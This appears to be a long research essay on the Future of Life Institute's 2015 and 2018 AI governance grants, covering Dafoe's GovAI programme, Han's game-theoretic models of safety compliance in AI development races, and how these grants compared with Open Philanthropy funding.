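Importance is a technology's economic or military value. An externality is a benefit or cost that a company or military service ignores because it falls on others. Nationalization here means the degree to which those effects matter for competition between countries, not state ownership. Because the terms multiply, a technology that scores near zero on any of them is not strategic. Machine guns, for example, are important but not strategic, because a government can buy them easily. Basic medical research has large benefits and the market underprovides it, but those benefits soon spread to rival countries.

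Ding and Dafoe described three ways private decisions can fall short of the national interest. Some industries, such as aircraft engines, are so expensive to enter that companies invest too little without state support. Others, such as railways in the nineteenth century, benefit the whole economy in ways their builders cannot charge for. A third problem is dependence on a few suppliers, as when the British blockade in the First World War cut Germany off from the Chilean nitrates it needed for explosives.

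They illustrated the theory with American fears of Japan in the 1980s and 1990s. In 1986 the US government treated the entire machine-tool industry as strategic and negotiated limits on imports. Japan dominated only some types of tool, and the limits held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain that could have reduced American dependence on Japan. Meanwhile, military planners overlooked rayon. In 1988 the only company making a rayon fibre essential to American missiles and rockets announced it was closing, and certifying a replacement would have taken longer than the remaining supply would last. Officials had to negotiate a deal to keep it open.

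By the same reasoning, calling all of AI strategic would be too crude. A government would do better to ask which parts, such as advanced chips, come from a few suppliers and have no good substitute. This is sensible advice, but the formula has no units, and two officials could score the same technology very differently. Mistakes are also easier to recognise 30 years later than at the time. Ding and Dafoe accepted that their framework could not settle such debates and offered the history to illustrate the framework rather than test it.

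### What part of the budget FLI paid

The table shows the grants that funders made specifically for Dafoe's programme or for joint work with it from 2017 to 2020.

| Funder | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Two gifts to Yale for Dafoe's research | $299,320 |
| Open Philanthropy | Gift to Oxford for the same research | $429,770 |
| FLI | The four workstreams | $276,000 |
| Ethics and Governance of AI Fund | A joint project with the political scientist Baobao Zhang | $250,000 |
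| Open Philanthropy | General support, including visiting researchers | $450,000 |

Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI* page dates the last grant to May 2020. The table's five rows add up to about $1.7 million, of which FLI paid 16% and Open Philanthropy 69%. FLI's share of the programme's total funding was probably smaller, because the programme also benefited from money that the table leaves out. Open Philanthropy had awarded £13.3 million to FHI as a whole, and GovAI also thanked the Leverhulme Trust and the European Research Council for their support. None of these funders published how much of this money reached Dafoe's team.

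An estimate based on staff numbers is similar. GovAI reported five core researchers in 2018, seven in 2019 and nine in 2020, or roughly 21 years of work. If each researcher cost $90,000 a year, FLI's grant could have paid for about three of those years.

Even that may overstate what the grant added, because another $276,000 does not necessarily buy another three years of research when hiring is the main constraint. In 2018 GovAI already had many applicants and was trying to increase its capacity to hire them. Slow hiring later left much of FHI's largest grant unspent.

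### From programme to independent centre

GovAI left Oxford in June 2021. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* page, Open Philanthropy had given it nearly $3 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund more than $600,000 and Effective Altruism Funds more than $170,000. FLI is not on that list. GovAI is now a US nonprofit with a British subsidiary.

Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder, is now Director of Frontier Safety and Governance at Google DeepMind and sits on GovAI's board, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Allan Dafoe* page. This connection is relevant to GovAI's writing about AI companies. GovAI was still active in early 2026, when *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco and Trager, 2025) went online. The paper lists both GovAI and FLI among its co-authors' institutions.

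FLI funded what became GovAI, as people sometimes say, and the 2018 grant is better evidence of this than the looser connection through the Oxford-Cambridge strategy centre. But FLI did not found GovAI and was not its main supporter. Dafoe and Carrick Flynn had started their research group in 2016, and Open Philanthropy was paying for Dafoe's work in Oxford before FLI opened its second round. In its 2019 report, GovAI thanked several funders, including FLI, but "especially" Open Philanthropy.

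## The 2018 grant to model safety incentives in an AI race

The other governance award of 2018 went to The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University in Middlesbrough. FLI recommended $224,747 for a mathematical study of what would make competing AI developers keep a safety agreement. According to Vrije Universiteit Brussel, Han applied with Luís Moniz Pereira of Lisbon and Tom Lenaerts of Brussels. Teesside University dates the project from November 2018 to July 2021, so the grant came to about $84,000 a year.

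The abstract in the Future of Life Institute's *Incentives for Safety Agreement Compliance in AI Race* (2023) begins with the concern that developers in a race will neglect safety. Han proposed to compare rewards with penalties, and to compare incentives that rivals apply to one another with incentives from an institution. He wanted high compliance with safety agreements "without undue restrictions that would slow down development". Han asked what would make developers want to keep such agreements, whereas Dafoe's programme had planned to study whether anyone could verify them.

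This grant's results are easier to trace than those of Dafoe's grant, because Han, Pereira and Lenaerts acknowledged the FLI grant by number in their main papers.

### Evolutionary game theory

Game theory studies situations in which each player's result depends on what the others do. In its standard form, players reason their way to the best move. In evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed to explain how behaviour spreads among animals, each member of a large population instead follows a simple rule, such as "always take precautions". Members meet, collect payoffs and tend to copy those who did better.

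In Han's models, the chance that one player copies another is 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much more the other player earned and β is how strongly payoffs influence imitation. With β at 0.1, a player has a 50% chance of copying someone who earned the same amount and about an 88% chance of copying someone who earned 20 more. Players also occasionally switch rules at random. The calculation gives the share of time the population spends following each rule.

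This approach suits companies that imitate successful competitors. It is less suited to a race that happens only once, because there are no earlier races to learn from.

### The basic model

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, described a race between two teams to dominate some field of AI. In each round, a team either follows safety precautions or skips them. Precautions cost money and slow the team down. The model has six main parameters:

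| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| B | Prize for finishing first, shared in a tie | 10,000 |
| W | Development steps needed to finish | 100 |
| s | Speed of a team that skips safety (a safe team's speed is 1) | 1.5 |
| c | Cost of safety in each round | 1 |
| b | Income from the market in each round, which the teams share according to speed | 4 |
| p | Probability of disaster for a team that always skips safety | 90%, 60% or 20% |

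A disaster wipes out everything the unsafe team has earned. A team that skips safety in half the rounds faces half the risk. The full model also includes a chance that an unsafe team gets caught and loses that round's income. The example leaves this out because it makes little difference in a short race.

The table gives a team's average payoff per round.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
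| **Team is safe** | B/2W + b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| **Team is unsafe** | (1 − p) × (sB/W + sb/(s + 1)) | (1 − p) × (sB/2W + b/2) |

Two safe teams finish together after W rounds and split the prize, so each receives B/2W per round. An unsafe team finishes in W/s rounds. If it avoids disaster, it takes the whole prize against a safe rival, worth sB/W per round, and the rival gets only its share of the market.

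### Three levels of risk

With the example's values, two safe teams earn 51 each, and a safe team with an unsafe rival earns 0.6. The other payoffs depend on the risk of disaster:

| Risk of disaster | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | What spreads | What pays both teams more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15.2 | 7.7 | Safety | Safety |
| 60% | 61.0 | 30.8 | Risk-taking | Safety |
| 20% | 121.9 | 61.6 | Risk-taking | Risk-taking |

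At 90%, a team with a safe rival earns 51 by being safe and 15.2 by being unsafe. If its rival is unsafe, it does slightly better by being unsafe too. When the rival is equally likely to be either, safe teams earn 25.8 on average and unsafe teams 11.5, so teams come to copy the safe ones without outside pressure.

At 60%, a team gets a higher payoff by skipping safety, whatever its rival does. Both teams therefore skip it and get 30.8, although they would have gotten 51 if both had been careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of individual incentives leading a group to a bad result.

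**At 20%**, both teams skip safety and earn 61.6, which is more than the 51 they would get from being careful.

A rule that forces both teams to be safe therefore changes nothing in the first case, raises their payoff from 30.8 to 51 in the second, and lowers it from 61.6 to 51 in the third. This is why Han and colleagues argued that regulating a short race helps only when the risk is intermediate.

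The boundaries between the cases follow from the payoff table. When the prize is much larger than the income from each round, the terms with b and c hardly matter. Two safe teams then do better than two unsafe ones if B/2W is greater than (1 − p) × sB/2W, which simplifies to:

p > 1 − 1/s

For safety to spread unaided, it has to earn more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. That requires B/2W to be greater than (1 − p) × 3sB/2W, or:

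p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If skipping safety makes a team 1.5 times as fast (s = 1.5), the dilemma covers risks from about 33% to 78%. If it triples the team's speed, the range is 67% to 89%.

More competitors make the dilemma worse. With five teams, the dilemma's upper boundary rises from 78% to 94%, because a single unsafe team can beat all the careful ones.

In a very long race, with the prize perhaps a million steps away, the prize adds almost nothing to each round's payoff, and teams care more about steady income and about not getting caught cutting corners on safety. A team can also start safely and then copy its rival's last move, which deters the rival from acting unsafely. Han and colleagues found that teams in long races could be too cautious, and that a regulator might need to encourage risk-taking. Their advice therefore depends on both how soon someone will win and the level of risk.

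### Sanctions and rewards

In the next paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues let safe teams change their rivals' speed. A safe team could slow an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate, or speed up a safe rival by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slowed the team that took it.

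Sanctions worked over a wide range of conditions. Even a sanction that slowed both teams equally could make safe behavior spread in part of the dilemma zone, and one strong enough to stop both teams worked throughout the zone. But sanctions that greatly slowed the punished team while barely slowing the team imposing them also suppressed risk-taking at low levels of risk, where it would have benefited both teams more, a problem Han and colleagues called over-regulation.

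Rewards did not cause over-regulation, but they helped only if the recipient gained more speed than the giver lost. A rewarding strategy beats an unsafe one when:

p > 1 − (1 + gain − loss)/(3s)

If a reward adds 3 to the recipient's speed and takes 1.5 from the giver's, the boundary falls from 78% to 44%. Rewards are also open to free-riding, since a safe team does best by accepting them and giving none. In the simulations, teams that gave rewards stayed rare but helped ordinary safe teams displace unsafe ones. When both incentives were available, teams that used sanctions displaced those that gave rewards.

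Han and colleagues concluded that rewards are the safer choice when a technology's risk is unknown, and sanctions are better when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products. They assumed that only safe teams use sanctions, and only against unsafe rivals. Real companies would also have a reason to accuse careful competitors to slow them down.

### Voluntary commitments

A regulator would have to know the risk in advance to avoid over-regulation. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines a possible way around this requirement, in which each team may offer to commit to safety before the race. The commitment takes effect only if both teams agree, and only a team that breaks its promise faces a penalty. Most teams willing to commit skip safety if their rival refuses.

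The earlier example shows why this can work. When the risk is 60%, a team that refuses to commit ends up in an unsafe race and earns 30.8, while two teams that commit and keep their word earn 51 each, minus any cost of making the agreement. When the risk is 20%, a team that refuses earns 61.6 and nobody punishes it. Teams therefore tend to commit when safety benefits them both, without a regulator setting the rule for each technology.

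The weak point is that a team can promise safety and then skip it. At 60%, such a team earns 61 if its partner does not respond, so the penalty has to be effective. If the penalty cuts the cheater's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and slows the honest team by only 0.3, the honest team continues at 0.7 and wins. If it slows the honest team by 1, that team stops altogether and the cheater still wins, only later. In the simulations, some cheaters survived when penalties were this inefficient. Penalties from an outside institution gave similar results to penalties from the other team.

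The model also assumes that partners notice the cheating, which leaves out the problem of verification. A regulator does not have to estimate the risk, but the teams still need some experience of it, because they learn which choice works better by copying successful players. They could plausibly learn this way from faulty products, but not from a disaster that nobody would survive.

### Unequal developers

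The basic model treats all developers as equally connected and equally influential. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) dropped this assumption in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placing developers in networks where each one competed with its neighbours and copied them. The results hardly changed in a regular grid, where every developer had the same number of neighbours. In networks where a few developers had many connections and most had few, unsafe behaviour became less common in short races, which reduced the dilemma but did not eliminate it.

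In short races, well-connected developers tended to choose safety, and others copied them. When Cimpeanu and colleagues made a few of these developers permanently safe, much of the network followed. This suggests that a regulator could focus on the most influential companies. But in long races, making only the best-connected developer permanently safe was usually enough to make everyone safe, even when more risk-taking would have been better.

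These results only partly answer the objection. The benefit nearly vanished when the researchers divided each developer's payoff by its number of connections, so the benefit depends on well-connected developers earning more in total. Many of the simulations also had about 1,000 developers, but only a handful of companies compete to build the most advanced AI.

### What counts as a benefit

A more basic problem is that Han and colleagues measured social welfare as the average payoff of the racing teams, which leaves out the public's losses. An extension let a disaster harm the safe rival too, which made little difference in short races, but it still excluded the public. In the 20% example, two unsafe teams together earn about 21 more per round than two safe ones, and each unsafe team has a 20% chance of disaster. The extra risk would no longer be worthwhile if a disaster's harm to the public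 exceeded about 53 on the same scale, roughly what one team earns in a safe race.

Averaging payoffs per round also makes speed very valuable in the model. Two unsafe teams finish in 67 rounds instead of 100, so the same prize counts for 50% more. Averaging makes sense if the teams can immediately start another equally valuable race. If there is only one race, the total payoff matters instead. Each safe team's total is about 5,100, and each unsafe team's is 5,133 × (1 − p). Risk-taking is then better for both teams only when the risk is below 1%, and the dilemma exists from there to about 66%.

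This choice matters for AGI, to which FLI restricted the 2018 round. The median answer in the AI Impacts survey was a 5% risk of disaster. With per-round averages, that risk is well inside the range where the model favours risk-taking, but with totals it is inside the dilemma, where regulation helps. The conclusion that regulation can do harm at low risk is therefore much less secure for a single race to AGI than for repeated competition over ordinary products.

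*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) also objects that existing models concentrate on arms races and winner-take-all contests. But developers can cooperate, for example by sharing safety tests or looking for flaws in one another's systems. A smaller or more widely shared prize would weaken the incentive to cut corners.

### Testing the model on people

The early papers contained no data on how people behave in a race. FLI later funded a second project at Teesside, outside the two Musk-funded rounds, to test the predictions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reported results from 338 people who played the game online in pairs.

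Each participant ran an imaginary company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. The speeds and round-by-round payoffs matched the example above, but the prize was only 100. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The maximum risk of losing everything was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and applied only to participants who won or tied.

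The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at a 90% risk than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. Their other main prediction, that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices, also failed. The first result doesn't fit the theory well, because the basic model puts a 60% risk in the dilemma and a 90% risk in the zone where safety spreads unaided. Fernández Domingos and Han's analysis of the shorter game also favoured a safe start only at 90%.

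They then searched the data for other patterns, and the clearest was that people responded to their rivals. Among participants who were level with their rival and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8. Those who were behind also tended to take more risks than those in the lead. In the 2019 model, by contrast, adding players who copied their rivals had made no difference to short races.

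Fernández Domingos and Han built a new model around such players. It roughly matched the behaviour at each level of risk, but the best fit required a lot of randomness in players' choices, and they designed the model after seeing the data. They acknowledged that the analysis of rivals' moves was exploratory and could not establish cause and effect. The participants were members of the public, 44% of them from South Africa, playing for small stakes. Their behaviour supports the general idea that competitors provoke one another into taking risks, but it is weak evidence for the exact levels of risk at which a government should step in.

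A month later, researchers had leading language models play the same game, running two or more companies in a race. The models followed more extreme policies than people did, according to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026). This finding is useful to anyone considering language models as substitutes for human participants, an approach that Teesside University had included in the programme of a workshop on AI governance in March 2025.

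### Use by policymakers

When FLI announced the award, Han hoped the project would lead to "model-based advice" on when and how to regulate AI, Conn reported. No government or regulator appears to have used the results. Teesside University lists three papers and three items of press coverage for the project, but no official report, consultation or policy that draws on it.

The models would be difficult to apply in any case, because a regulator would need to know how much time a company saves by skipping precautions, how likely a disaster is and how close the race is to its end. Han and colleagues turned to modelling because nobody had good data on these questions. The organisers of the 2025 workshop still cited the lack of data on whether AI policies work as a reason to use models.

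## How much governance money the two rounds added

FLI recommended about $3 million for AI governance across the two rounds, roughly a third of its total recommendations. Musk supplied between $2 million and $3 million of that, depending on how one counts the grants and divides the 2015 money. In 2016 the FLI grants made up about half of the field's spending on long-term AI strategy. Less than three years later, Open Philanthropy made a single governance grant 18 times as large as all of FLI's governance grants combined.

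### The governance share of each round

The share depends on which grants count. A narrow count includes only projects that asked what laws, public policies or international agreements should say about AI. In 2015 these were Bostrom's strategy centre, Roff's work on autonomous weapons, Asaro's on liability and Webb's on taxes and subsidies:

$1,500,000 + $136,918 + $116,974 + $76,318 = $1,830,210

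A broad count includes every policy and strategy grant. It adds Wallach's workshops, Wooldridge's project on a code of ethics, Cotton-Barratt's on funding priorities, Baum's risk model, Vardi's summit and Grace's forecasting:

$180,000 + $125,000 + $119,670 + $100,000 + $69,000 + $49,310 = $642,980

That brings the 2015 total to $2,473,190. In 2018, the grants to Dafoe and Han belong in either count:

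$276,000 + $224,747 = $500,747

| | 2015 | 2018 | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All awards | $6,704,830 | $2,000,036 | $8,704,866 |
| Narrow count | $1,830,210 (27%) | $500,747 (25%) | $2,330,957 (27%) |
| Broad count | $2,473,190 (37%) | $500,747 (25%) | $2,973,937 (34%) |

The 2015 percentages are based on the individual awards listed in the Future of Life Institute's annual report. Using the rounded total of $6.5 million on the institute's programme page, the narrow share is 28%, the broad share is 38%, and the strategy centre's share is 23% rather than 22%.

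On the broad count, governance's share of the money seems to have fallen between the rounds, but a few borderline cases could change that. Adding Wellman's study of AI in the financial system would raise the 2015 share to 40%. The nearest equivalent in Conn's published list of 2018 awards is José Hernández-Orallo's $220,000 project at Cambridge on types of AGI and their risks. The 2018 round had only ten awards, so counting this one would raise that year's share from 25% to 36%.

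The 2015 figure also depends heavily on one grant, to the strategy centre, which accounted for 61% of the governance money on the broad count and 82% on the narrow one. The other nine governance grants averaged about $108,000, compared with $157,000 for the 27 grants on other subjects. Excluding the centre's grant, governance received less than a fifth of the money.

Both results are close to FLI's tentative plans of 35% for policy, law, ethics and economics in 2015 and 30% for all non-technical work in 2018.

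The amount available each year fell much more than the share did. If the governance grants in both rounds lasted three years on average, the 2015 grants provided about $824,000 a year and the 2018 grants provided $167,000, a fifth as much. None of the leaders of the nine smaller governance projects in 2015 won an award in 2018.

### Musk's dollars and Open Philanthropy's

Musk paid for all the 2018 awards, so only the 2015 money has to be divided between him and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy gave $1,186,000, which is 17.7% of the total value of the awards listed for 2015, or 18.2% of FLI's rounded total for that round.

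The simplest method is to assume that every grant drew on both donors in the same proportion. On that assumption, Open Philanthropy paid about $437,000 of the $2,473,190 in the broad count, and Musk paid the other $2,036,000. The University of Oxford likewise named both donors as funders of the strategy centre's grant.

But a proportional split does not show which projects would have gone unfunded without each donor. When Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, about eight of the 37 projects that eventually won grants were below the funding line. If each donor is credited with the projects that depended on their money, Musk paid for everything above the line and Open Philanthropy paid for the eight or so projects below it, which averaged about $148,000 each.

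Open Philanthropy did not name the eight projects, but the size of its contribution limits the possibilities. The strategy centre cost more than the whole $1,186,000, so it cannot have been one of them. The other nine governance grants total $973,190. The eight could have included anywhere from none of these nine to all but the smallest, Grace's. If governance projects were as likely as any others to be among the eight, they would have made up about two of them.

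| How the donors' money is divided | Musk's part of the 2015 broad count | Open Philanthropy's part |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionally | $2,036,000 | $437,000 |
| Marginally, with no governance projects below the line | $2,473,000 | $0 |
| Marginally, with two of average size below the line | $2,257,000 | $216,000 |
| Marginally, with the eight largest of the nine below the line | $1,549,000 | $924,000 |

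The last row is an unlikely extreme, because the panel would have had to rank nearly every small governance project below nearly every technical one.

Including the 2018 grants, Musk's contribution to governance funding comes to about $2.5 million under the proportional split and between $2.05 million and $2.97 million under the marginal split. On the narrow count, the proportional figure is about $2.0 million.

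The marginal view is better suited to judging Open Philanthropy's decision, but Open Philanthropy thought FLI might have funded some of the eight anyway by cutting other grants. In that case, Open Philanthropy's money partly protected the budgets of projects above the line, and the true division is closer to the proportional one. FLI was already pressing applicants to ask for less, so further cuts were a realistic possibility.

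The marginal view also depends on who committed money first. It treats Musk's $6 million as given because he had pledged it before Open Philanthropy made any decision. Open Philanthropy accepted that the competition would have gone ahead without its money, and considered that money's effect on the round's wider benefits relatively small. But without Musk there would have been no competition for Open Philanthropy to join, so in that sense he was responsible for the whole round.

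The projects below the funding cutoff do not seem to have been much worse than the rest. After reading their first-year reports, Open Philanthropy judged that six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Lempel thought the result was worth the money but was less sure it was worth the substantial time he had spent.

### What share of the field this was

In August 2015, just after the first awards, the charity evaluator GiveWell, which then housed Open Philanthropy, listed the other organisations working on the subject in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). It put the annual budgets of FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at about $1 million each, and mentioned a couple of newer organisations. The $7 million round was therefore more than three times the two main institutes' combined annual budgets.

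A more detailed estimate came out in February 2017 in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, which Farquhar wrote for the Centre for Effective Altruism. The paper covers organisations explicitly trying to reduce the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe from superintelligent machines. It puts their total spending at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and forecasts $10.5 million for 2017.

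Farquhar tried to count money when researchers used it instead of when a donor announced it. He assumed that they spent none of the FLI grants in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later, because universities take months to process a grant. The 37% seems reasonable. FLI spent $2.9 million in 2015, 89% of it on the research grants, so the first instalments came to about $2.6 million, or 38% of the awards. Farquhar's schedule in effect moves those payments to 2016.

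Spending on AI strategy alone can be calculated from the budget lines for individual organisations, which match his totals for 2014 to 2016 apart from rounding. It was about $1.50 million in 2016, of which $0.78 million (52%) came through FLI. The forecast for 2017 was $2.14 million, with $0.74 million (35%) through FLI. The strategy centre accounted for $0.5 million in each year. Nearly all the money from other sources was FHI's own budget, at $0.7 million in 2016 and $1.3 million in 2017.

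These figures are rough. They are in units of $10,000, so the $49,310 for AI Impacts becomes $0.02 million in each year. Some are guesses, including the $20,000 and $100,000 for the research group on the global politics of AI that Dafoe had helped to start. Their categories also differ from those in the broad count above. Strategy includes Wellman's financial simulations and two largely technical projects: David Parkes's at Harvard, on designing rules for interactions among AI systems, and Bart Selman's at Cornell, on computational complexity. Roff, Asaro and Vardi are left out, while Wooldridge is under ethics and Wallach under outreach.

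The lower half of this table corrects for that. The nine smaller grants in the broad count total $973,190. On Farquhar's schedule, their recipients spent $360,000 in 2016 and $302,000 in 2017. The table adds the centre's $0.5 million a year to these amounts and keeps the original figures for money from other sources.

| Spending on strategy and governance | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Original classification: total | $1.50 million | $2.14 million |
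| Original classification: through FLI | $0.78 million (52%) | $0.74 million (35%) |
| Broad count: total | $1.58 million | $2.20 million |
| Broad count: through FLI | $0.86 million (54%) | $0.80 million (36%) |

The errors nearly cancel out, but these figures still include Open Philanthropy's money. Excluding its 17.7% of the FLI grants, Musk's share is about $0.71 million, or about half of the $1.43 million in strategy money that came from donors other than Open Philanthropy in 2016. This assumes that none of FHI's own strategy budget came from Open Philanthropy.

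The definition of the field affects FLI's share more than any of these corrections. Farquhar excluded people working on near-term AI policy, which probably explains why Roff and Asaro are missing. Including campaigns against autonomous weapons, legal research on self-driving cars and university work on automation and jobs would make FLI's share much smaller. On the other hand, the figures count all of FHI's spending outside the strategy centre as AI strategy, although FHI also studied other risks. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which had a 2017 budget of $0.5 million, is listed under ethics, but some of its work was on policy. Including its whole budget would lower FLI's 2017 share from 36% to 30%.

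Even with FLI's help, strategy was falling behind technical research. Its share of all spending fell from 46% in 2014, when FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were almost the only organizations in the field, to 23% in 2016. Farquhar suggested this was because it is harder to specify what strategy researchers should do and how to train them. He put the growth in strategy budgets in 2016 at about 20%, but the budget lines imply about 60%, so he may have left out some of the small FLI projects. By either figure, strategy grew more slowly than the whole field, which doubled.

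Farquhar also warned of a possible "funding cliff" in 2018, when the FLI grants and some of FHI's other academic funding would end. FLI's second round came too late and was too small to prevent a drop in its governance funding, but by then Open Philanthropy was spending far more than FLI.

### Open Philanthropy's own governance grants

Berger and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that Open Philanthropy started working on AI risk in 2015, when few other philanthropists were interested. Its first large grant for strategy came in March 2017, when it recommended £1,620,452 ($1,995,425) in general support for FHI. FHI planned to put £1 million of this into its reserves and use the rest mainly to hire junior staff.

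In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended a much larger series of awards to FHI, worth up to £13,428,434 over three years. It had committed $12,250,810 of this by early 2021, and the rest depended on FHI's success in hiring. According to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), this was the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and £6 million of it was committed up front.

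In January 2019, Open Philanthropy made its largest governance grant, giving Georgetown University in Washington $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET advises US policymakers, at first mainly on AI.

| Open Philanthropy grant | Amount | Compared with all FLI governance grants (broad count) |
|---|---|---|
| FHI, general support (2017) | $1,995,425 | 0.7 times |
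| FHI, AI, biosecurity and other work (2018) | $12,250,810 | 4.1 times |
| Georgetown University, to found CSET (2019) | $55,000,000 | 18.5 times |
| Dafoe's programme, three grants (2017 to 2020) | $1,179,090 | 0.4 times |

The FHI grants also funded work outside governance. The 2018 awards covered biosecurity and a training programme for researchers as well, and Open Philanthropy did not publish how much went to the Governance of AI Programme. If about a quarter did, that would equal all of FLI's governance funding from both rounds. Without the FHI grants, the other two rows still total $56.2 million, about 19 times FLI's total.

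Open Philanthropy continued to support the same institutions. By July 2022 it had given GovAI nearly $3 million, which may include one of the three grants in the last row. Its published list also includes $939,263 for doctoral positions at FHI and $3,121,861 for research scholars there in 2021. The FHI grants were for training researchers in several subjects, so not all of them should be counted as governance money.

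Among the other funders, the Leverhulme Trust gave the most to a single centre. Its £10 million was ten times what the Oxford-Cambridge strategy centre received, or about three times as much per year if the FLI grant lasted three years. The European Research Council's award to the Future of Humanity Institute was also larger than the strategy centre's grant. The $27 million Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Effective Altruism Funds each put less than $1 million into GovAI's work.

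### Open Philanthropy's verdict on the policy projects

The totals do not show whether the work would have happened without FLI. The best outside evidence on that is the review that Open Philanthropy published in April 2017, when the projects had been running for about a year and a half. It sorted many of the 37 grants into groups without naming most of the projects:

| Group | Grants | Open Philanthropy's view |
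|---|---|---|
| Likely to help the field grow | 4 | Particularly promising |
| Other promising projects | 9 | It might have funded them itself, and they probably needed this competition |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | At least some were somewhat likely to have happened anyway, and it probably would not have funded them directly |
| People and groups in effective altruism | 8 | Somewhat likely to have pursued similar projects anyway |
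| Center for Applied Rationality and its summer programme | 2 | Likely to be valuable |

Open Philanthropy counted only six policy and strategy projects, while the broad count has ten. It may have left out the grants to Bostrom, Cotton-Barratt, Grace and Baum because they belonged to or had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Without those four, exactly six governance grants remain, to Roff, Asaro, Webb, Wooldridge, Wallach and Vardi. The match could be a coincidence, but the grouping is plausible.

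If this reading is right, Open Philanthropy's least enthusiastic verdict applied to $704,210 of grants and not to the $1.5 million strategy centre. That would also fit its announcement a month earlier of nearly $2 million for FHI, whose strategy work it evidently thought was worth supporting. Its doubt about the centre would have been that Bostrom and his colleagues might have done similar work anyway.

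### Independence and value

Open Philanthropy's lack of interest in the six policy projects is good evidence that FLI made its own choices. A new donor that supports only what the largest existing funder already likes adds money to the field but not variety. FLI spent part of Musk's money on projects on weapons, liability and jobs, which Open Philanthropy would probably have passed over, so researchers interested in those subjects had somewhere else to apply.

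The same evidence counts against the value of the projects, since a well-informed funder looked at them and was not keen, but how much depends on what Open Philanthropy was looking for. Muehlhauser explained in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020) that Open Philanthropy concentrated on "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Asaro's shopping assistants and Vardi's summit on jobs concerned nearer and smaller changes. A funder could think them good projects and still reject them for not serving its main purpose.

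Muehlhauser also gave a more general reason for caution about policy work. Open Philanthropy often could not tell whether achieving a policy goal would make things better or worse. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, for example, might reduce the risk of catastrophe or shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards.

Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected benefit is 40 units. If it also has a 30% chance of causing 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to 10 units (0.4 × 100 − 0.3 × 100), a quarter of the original figure.

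This reasoning favours researching which policies would help, and training people who might work on them, over advocating a particular policy. The objection is stronger against a campaign than against most of what FLI funded. Roff's project took a clear position on weapons, but Asaro, Baum and Wooldridge were mainly trying to clarify the questions. Open Philanthropy also had low confidence in its verdict, so it is weak evidence about any one project.

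FLI's independence also had limits. Amodei's place on the review panel and Lempel's work on budgets gave Open Philanthropy more influence on the 2015 round than its 18% share of the money. Musk funded all the 2018 awards, but Open Philanthropy had become a regular supporter of FLI itself. Open Philanthropy lists six grants to FLI totalling $1,912,000, of which $726,000 was general support. It says one general support grant of $100,000 was primarily for organising and administering a request for proposals for technical research on AI risk. If that was the 2018 competition, Open Philanthropy helped to pay for running it.

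### Would the work have happened anyway?

Open Philanthropy's two doubts about the policy projects have opposite implications for how much FLI's funding added. If some of the projects would have happened anyway, FLI added less than it spent. But if Open Philanthropy would not have funded them, they depended more on FLI, because they could not draw on the source of money that grew most over the next few years.

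Which effect matters more depends on the project. Vardi's summit had many other sponsors and could probably have gone ahead with a smaller budget. Webb and Asaro were academics who might have written on the same subjects as part of their ordinary work. Open Philanthropy had become more worried about researchers presenting already-planned work as AI safety research, but it did not connect this concern to the policy projects.

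An example with invented probabilities shows what matters most. Suppose the six policy grants each had a 30% chance of finding the same money elsewhere, and the grants to Bostrom, Cotton-Barratt, Grace and Baum each had a 50% chance. The expected addition is:

(0.7 × $704,210) + (0.5 × $1,768,980) = $1,377,437

That is 56% of the broad count for 2015. Lowering the probability for the strategy centre from 50% to 20% would raise the result by $450,000, nearly as much as the six policy projects contribute in total. Any estimate of what the round added to governance therefore depends mostly on what FHI would have done without its grant.

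There is only weak evidence on how much of the money was new. In the budget lines, the strategy centre's spending rises by $370,000 between 2015 and 2016, while FHI's other strategy spending falls by $100,000. If FHI moved $100,000 of existing work onto the new grant, about 27% of the centre's increase replaced existing spending and the rest was new. But the figure for FHI came from a conversation, and FHI's other strategy spending could have fallen for unrelated reasons.

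A grant that replaces existing spending can still be useful. If FHI would otherwise have paid Brundage from its reserves, the grant did not change the policy research but left FHI with more money for other work. Grants to a flexible institute like FHI can therefore add nearly their full value to its budget even when they add little to the project named in the application.

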